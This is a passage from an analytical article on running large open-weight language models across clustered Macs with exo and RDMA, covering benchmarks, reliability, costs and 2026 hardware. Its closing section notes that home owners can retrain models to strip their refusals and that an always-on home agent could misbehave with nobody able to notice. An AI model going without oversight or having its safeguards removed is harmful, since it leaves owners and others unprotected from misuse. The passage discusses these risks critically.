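| Qwen3 235B | exo | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | exo | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |

In the Qwen3 tests, llama.cpp became slower with every added Mac, while exo became faster. llama.cpp gives each machine a block of layers and can't use RDMA.

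Geerling's DeepSeek results of 27.8 tokens per second on two nodes and 32.5 on four came from Mac Studios, but some accounts attribute such rates to the wrong machines. Valiukas writes that later improvements brought the eight Mac minis from about 5 tokens per second to Geerling's figures. Two 64 GB minis couldn't hold the model, and the only rate EXO Labs reported for its minis was the original 5.37.

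DeepSeek ran 1.5 times as fast on four times the hardware. That is far below the 3.5 times that Hannun gives as the best case for MLX on four machines, and the 3.2 times that EXO Labs advertises for exo.

The times per token, which were 47.4 milliseconds on one Mac, 36.0 on two and 30.8 on four, suggest why. A fixed time of about 25 milliseconds, plus 23 milliseconds of work divided equally among the Macs, matches all three to within a millisecond. An M3 Ultra also needs almost exactly 23 milliseconds to read the 18.5 GB of parameters that a 4-bit DeepSeek uses for each token. So the Macs apparently divided the reading almost perfectly, but about half the time on one Mac went to other work that adding Macs didn't speed up.

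That fixed delay also occurred on a single Mac, so the connection can't be its main source. It more likely comes from the overhead of starting many small calculations. Cheema's team found this overhead in a Qwen 3.5 model that ran about 50% slower on Apple chips than they expected. Combining some of the steps made the model 30% faster. The same fixed delay of about 25 milliseconds also fits Geerling's three Qwen3 results.

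If this is right, that version of the software could not have exceeded about 40 tokens per second on DeepSeek with any number of Macs. Reducing the overhead would have helped more than going from four Macs to eight.

It would also explain why other models gain more. Apple's demonstration used Qwen 3.6 27B, which isn't a mixture of experts, and four M3 Ultras generated text nearly three times as fast as one. Apple seems to have run it at 16 bits, so each token required reading about 54 GB. A 4-bit DeepSeek requires only about a third as much reading per token, so there is less to split among the Macs.

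The speedup from RDMA depends on the baseline. Weinbach says that Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, ran at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA. But in Geerling's test, llama.cpp ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 18.5 tokens per second on two Macs without RDMA, and exo ran it at 21.6 with RDMA, only 17% faster. Weinbach's slow result probably came from a setup nobody would choose, tensor parallelism over a connection that didn't suit it.

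NetworkChuck got 28 tokens per second from Kimi K2 and 27 from DeepSeek V3.1 on four 512 GB machines. The video description lists the chip as an M4 Ultra, which must be a mistake for the M3 Ultra, the only one that came with 512 GB. The DeepSeek rate is lower than Geerling's 32.5, perhaps because the extra memory allowed a higher-precision copy. Llama 3.3 70B ran at 16 tokens per second, three times as fast as in NetworkChuck's earlier attempt.

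### How reliable was it?

Geerling concluded that the Macs "performed great... when they performed." The software was a prerelease version, and many bugs disappeared during testing, but Geerling was still glad to have a tool that could restart the whole cluster quickly. In a separate test that used Thunderbolt without RDMA, a scientific benchmark crashed both Macs after about a minute.

Geerling also had doubts about exo's developers, who "went AWOL for a while." When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, checked the public code in May 2025, the last change dated from March 21, around the time of the R1 demonstration, and 397 issues were open. Later that year, Geerling wrote in *I clustered four Framework Mainboards to test huge LLMs* that exo "seems unmaintained." He gave up on it after running into problems nobody had fixed.

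The developers had been working on exo 1.0 in private. They released it in December under an open-source license, with RDMA as the main new feature. Geerling thought the secrecy was probably a side effect of working so closely with Apple, but disliked it in an open-source project.

The new version needed many fixes. In January 2026, EXO Labs' *exo-explore/exo v1.0.65* fixed a fault that kept some clusters failing and restarting in a loop. According to *EXO v1.0.66 Release Notes*, the company then fixed a new fault that left models stuck while loading with RDMA and tensor parallelism. EXO Labs said that all models now worked in that mode on various combinations of Macs.

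A later EXO Labs release dealt with a worse problem, in which a Mac's graphics processor got stuck at full load until the owner restarted the machine. The cause was a setting that speeds up coordination between the graphics and main processors. Apple calls this setting critical for distributed work, so users couldn't turn it off without losing speed.

*Project Report* (2026), from UMFT, a medical university in Romania, describes getting four Mac Studios to work with exo and RDMA. When only Thunderbolt connected the machines, they often failed to detect each other. The team solved this by adding an ordinary Ethernet network for coordination and keeping Thunderbolt for the model's data.

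After that, pipeline parallelism was stable with all three models the team tried. Tensor parallelism was stable only with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. It worked intermittently with the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss and gave mixed results with the 20-billion version, so the team made pipeline parallelism its standard. This made the cluster dependable but gave up the faster individual answers that the team had added RDMA to get.

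## What Cheema says the demonstrations show, and how the case stands in 2026

A cluster of Macs costs as much as a car and takes patience to keep running, while DeepSeek and other companies serve the same models over the internet for a small fee. Cheema's reasons for owning a cluster anyway are more about control than speed.

### Control, access and price

In the 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Cheema said that if models run only in huge data centers, "you lose transparency and control over what's happening." He had loaded his private messages into a local model so that he could ask whether any were urgent without sending them to an outside service.

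By spring 2026, when he gave the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Cheema was more concerned with access. He expects AI to become something like an extension of a person's mind, and asked, "do I actually want to rent my brain?" Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had all locked out a friend of his in cybersecurity who had been attacking a system to find its weaknesses and secure it.

Cheema also worries about price. If the most capable models stay closed, he expects the few companies that own them to "rent-seek", charging what they like because customers have no alternative. Open-weight models could compete with closed ones, but only if people can afford to run them. He says having to buy a million dollars of hardware would be "a massive barrier."

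The argument about access is the strongest, since no company can switch off a model that is already on someone's disk. Privacy is also a real benefit, but sorting messages doesn't require a model with 671 billion parameters, and one ordinary Mac could do it. Cheema's argument about price leaves out that people can use an open-weight model without owning the hardware. Any company with servers can host it, and hosts offering the same model have to compete with each other. A host could still read a customer's prompts or close the account, but the customer could use the same model through another host.

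Cheema acknowledged the limits of home hardware. He estimated that running GLM-5.1 at its full 16 bits would take Mac Studios costing $40,000 and produce about 20 tokens per second, while cloud users are used to perhaps 50. He wouldn't tell friends to spend even $5,000 "unless they wanna experiment." He still relied on Anthropic's Opus and other cloud services, and said of his own cluster that "utilization is pretty low."

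Cheema was also suspicious of other people's demonstrations, because a post about running the trillion-parameter Kimi on a MacBook might be using a 1-bit copy with two experts per token instead of eight. EXO Labs has since launched local.ai, a site that publishes measurements for different models and hardware.

### Does the hardware pay for itself?

Cheema said the owner of a future home AI machine would "never have to pay for a token again", only for electricity. The R1 demonstration can be used to check what that is worth.

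The two Mac Studios generated 11 tokens per second. Running nonstop for a year, they would produce about 347 million tokens. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens when it launched R1 in January 2025, so that many tokens would have cost about $760. At that rate, $20,000 of hardware would take 26 years to pay for itself.

Electricity would take up a large part of the $760 yearly saving. One Mac Studio running R1 used a little under 200 watts in Dave Lee's test. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the pair would use roughly $300 to $600 of electricity a year, depending on how much power each Mac uses while it waits for the other. Few people need 347 million tokens a year, and at two hours of output a day, the yearly saving before electricity is $63.

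Macs look much better in this comparison when processing prompts, even though they do it slowly. A long prompt already lets the chip use each parameter many times, so a data center gains less from combining users. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million uncached prompt tokens. In SomeOddCodeGuy's test, one Mac Studio processed 189 prompt tokens per second with a 4-bit R1. If it did nothing else for a year, it would process 6 billion tokens, worth about $3,300. At that rate it would pay for itself in about three years, but hardly anyone has that much new text to process.

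Someone who is satisfied with GLM-5.1 could also rent it, so the cost of owning a cluster should be compared with that rental price rather than the price of an expensive closed model. *State of the Union* (Khalil, Cheema and colleagues, 2026), a conference panel, discussed why customers want a choice of models. According to the event's notes, Cheema objected to paying $50 per million tokens for a gigantic model when the task doesn't need one. At 20 tokens per second, the $40,000 cluster would generate 1.7 million tokens a day, worth $86 at that closed-model price, and would pay for itself in 15 months.

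### Can one household fill a batch?

Cheema himself raised the objection that data centers can batch requests from many users. He said that if batching made the cloud a hundred times cheaper, running models locally would always be expensive by comparison.

Cheema replied that one person can generate several requests too. Grok 4.20 answers a single question with at least four agents working together, and he thinks a home machine might run such a system at a batch size of eight. Software can also generate ten answers to the same question and have another model pick the best.

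This would help less than it sounds with a mixture of experts like DeepSeek V3. Suppose eight requests each choose eight of a layer's 256 experts at random. The number of different experts the machine has to read is then, on average:

256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)⁸) ≈ 57

With no overlap the number would be 64, so the eight requests share very little. They share the other active parameters, about 17 billion. The machine reads about 163 billion parameters to produce eight tokens, compared with 296 billion if it handled the requests one by one. By this calculation, total output rises by a factor of 1.8.

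The real gain could be larger. Geerling's tests suggested that a single Mac spends about half its time per token on fixed overhead, and if the eight requests shared that too, output would roughly triple. At that rate, each agent would write only about 8 tokens per second, compared with 21 for a single request. Agents working on the same subject may also use more of the same experts, which would add to the gain. Tripling the output of Cheema's two Macs would raise its value to about $2,300 a year, but only if eight agents had useful work day and night.

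Batching at home works much better with a model that isn't a mixture of experts, since every request uses all the same parameters, but Macs run those models slowly.

Cheema's more ambitious reply concerns continual learning, in which a model updates its parameters as someone uses it. If every user ends up with a different model, the cloud can no longer batch their requests, and he thinks local AI could become ten times cheaper relative to the cloud. He acknowledged that perhaps only a small part of the model would change, and a data center could then still share the rest among users. Training also takes far more calculation than generating text, and Macs are weakest at calculation.

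### Large models on a desk in 2026

Open-weight models kept growing after R1. In a 2026 post, antirez describes running DeepSeek V4 Pro, compressed to 2 bits, on a single 512 GB M3 Ultra. The Mac processed prompts at 150 tokens per second and generated 10 to 13 tokens per second, which antirez calls "usable for certain use cases." He puts the total cost at about 12,000 but doesn't state the currency.

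antirez reports that the model holds up very well at 2 bits, and had it write a C compiler. That is some evidence against dismissing heavy quantization, although Cheema's warning was about 1-bit models. One successful program doesn't measure how much accuracy the compression cost.

By then Apple had withdrawn the 512 GB option. Because memory chips were scarce, antirez doubted that a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra would appear. He thought the best machine for local AI was probably a laptop. A MacBook with an M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory could run the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, also at 2 bits, at 35 to 40 tokens per second for 6,000 to 7,000.

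Apple released the M5 Ultra, with up to 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second. But in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* reported a wait of 13 to 15 weeks and a price of at least $12,300 for its 256 GB test machine. In March 2025, a Mac Studio with twice as much memory cost $9,499.

Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) shows four of the new machines running Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. At 4 bits, the model took up 493 GB and generated more than 36 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of context. That is over three times the speed of Cheema's R1 demonstration, with a larger model but at half the precision.

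It is also only about a sixth of what the memory bandwidth allows. Reading 21 GB per token at a combined 4.8 TB per second gives a ceiling of 229 tokens per second. Geerling's older Macs reached a similar share of their ceiling with DeepSeek, so the overhead that slowed the earlier clusters still seems to be a problem.

NVIDIA's small computers may now be better value. At the 2026 panel, Cheema said that four DGX Sparks were running Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, at 30 tokens per second. He had quoted $4,000 for a Spark, so four would cost about $16,000. He didn't give the precision or the length of the prompt.

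| Hardware | Model | Bits | Approximate cost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two M3 Ultras (Cheema, 2025) | DeepSeek R1 671B | 8 | $20,000 | 11 |
| Four M3 Ultras (Cheema's estimate) | GLM-5.1 754B | 16 | $40,000 | 20 |
| One M3 Ultra (antirez) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 12,000 | 10–13 |
| One M5 Max laptop (antirez) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2 | 6,000–7,000 | 35–40 |
| Four DGX Sparks (Cheema) | Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B | Not stated | $16,000 | 30 |
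| Four M5 Ultras (Apple) | Muse Spark Open 816B | 4 | $49,200 or more | 36 |

The last cost assumes four machines like the one Tom's Hardware tested, which would have enough memory. antirez doesn't name the currency.

The M5 Ultra improves most on long prompts. In Apple's tests with smaller models on one machine, it produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra. Cheema argued in his talk that, with good caching, prefill "doesn't actually matter that much".

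That depends on the cache working. In *qMLX*, Marzuki (2026) describes waiting three to five minutes for the first token after asking a follow-up question in a 50,000-token conversation on a Mac Studio. That is 170 to 280 tokens per second, a plausible speed for processing the whole conversation again. One bug Marzuki had to fix was a timestamp in the standing instructions. If text near the start changes with every request, the software can't reuse its work on anything that follows.

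Marzuki had also tried DeepSeek V4 Flash and found it too slow for long texts and unreliable as a coding agent. antirez was much happier with the same model on a laptop, so a good token rate isn't enough to show that a setup is useful.

### How close is this to the frontier?

When Cheema talks about running "frontier" AI at home, he usually means the best open-weight model. The best closed models were still some months ahead in late 2026. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) describes the gap as narrowing, but it gives no figure, and the organization campaigns for open source. At the panel, Cheema called the newer GLM 5.2 "Opus level", also without giving test results. He was still using Opus himself, which suggests that the difference mattered for his work, at least in the spring.

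Owners also depend on companies to keep releasing models. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Alibaba's Qwen models made up more than half of all open-model downloads by March 2026. Alibaba has since kept its most advanced Qwen models closed but still releases others as open weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely, but it will gradually fall behind if its developer stops publishing new ones.

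### The $5,000 forecast

Cheema predicted that within eighteen months, or by about autumn 2027, $5,000 would buy "close to frontier level performance running quite fast." When an audience member asked about timing, he said it was an estimate.

If "quite fast" means the 50 tokens per second he associates with the cloud, the price has to fall from his $40,000 to $5,000 while the speed rises from 20 tokens per second to 50, a twentyfold improvement in speed per dollar. Cheema believes a hundredfold improvement is possible through better models and software combined.

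Some evidence suggests that software is improving quickly. Cheema told the panel that EXO Labs and NVIDIA engineers had taken about three weeks to make the Spark ten times as fast as it was with NVIDIA's existing setup for an AI agent. They mostly adjusted settings designed for data centers. However, he didn't define the task behind the figure, and the gain from correcting those settings can't be repeated.

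Hardware prices have risen, so most of the improvement would have to come from smaller models. Cheema pointed to Google's Gemma 4, which is tiny but seemed to him better than the best model of two years earlier. He also said that "the bar is always moving," so a $5,000 machine that matches the best models of spring 2026 is easier to imagine than one that matches the best of late 2027.

He also expects many everyday tasks to stop benefiting from more intelligent models. Once a model transcribes speech or summarizes email well enough, a larger one adds little, and people might eventually do 99% of what they need locally. This is probably his most convincing argument for home AI, but it is less helpful as an argument for clusters, because a household that is happy with a small model needs only one computer.

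Mac clusters may soon be easier to set up. AppleInsider's *Apple's 'Harbor' app will make running local AI across multiple Macs trivial* (2026) reports that Apple is developing an app to turn several Macs into a private AI server. Apple would then compete with exo as well as being its main hardware supplier.

### Who watches a model at home?

A provider that can lock out Cheema's friend can also lock out a criminal. Companies that run models on their own servers can look for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. They can't do this when a model runs on someone's own computer, because nobody else sees the prompts or can recall the copy. The owner can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

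In *the open weight dilemma*, a 2026 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, the speaker argued that open-weight models have real offensive hacking abilities and that attackers need less and less skill. The speaker also warned that well-meant rules such as the EU's AI Act could accidentally kill open source.

Supporters of open weights see the owner's freedom as a benefit. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry coalition letter from July 2026, praises models that anyone can "inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". NVIDIA sells hardware to people who run such models. Inspection helps outside researchers find flaws that a company might miss or hide, but people who can modify a model can also remove its safeguards.

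Cybersecurity is a hard case for both sides. Testing a system's defenses and attacking it can look identical to the company providing the model, so a provider strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop some defenders, as happened to Cheema's friend. A model on a home cluster would have helped the friend, but it would help an attacker just as readily.

Cheema has made no known public statement on this problem. The closest is another panel remark, attributed to him in the event's notes, that customers don't want to lose a model overnight "because of some safety risk or whatever." Another panelist had just mentioned that Anthropic's Fable model was available again. Cheema also encouraged the audience to support RightToIntelligence.org, which campaigns for access to open models. He treated the withdrawal of a model over safety as a business risk for customers and didn't discuss what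 should happen if the danger is real.

Home clusters probably add little to that danger now. Publishing the weights creates most of it, and a malicious user can rent a server by the hour instead of spending $40,000 on Macs. This would change if millions of homes had a $5,000 machine with the same capability.

Cheema would like such a machine to run an agent around the clock with access to all of its owner's data. If the agent misbehaved, the owner might be the only person who could notice. And if the model also kept learning from its owner, as he hopes, the developer would have safety-tested a different version of the model from the one running.
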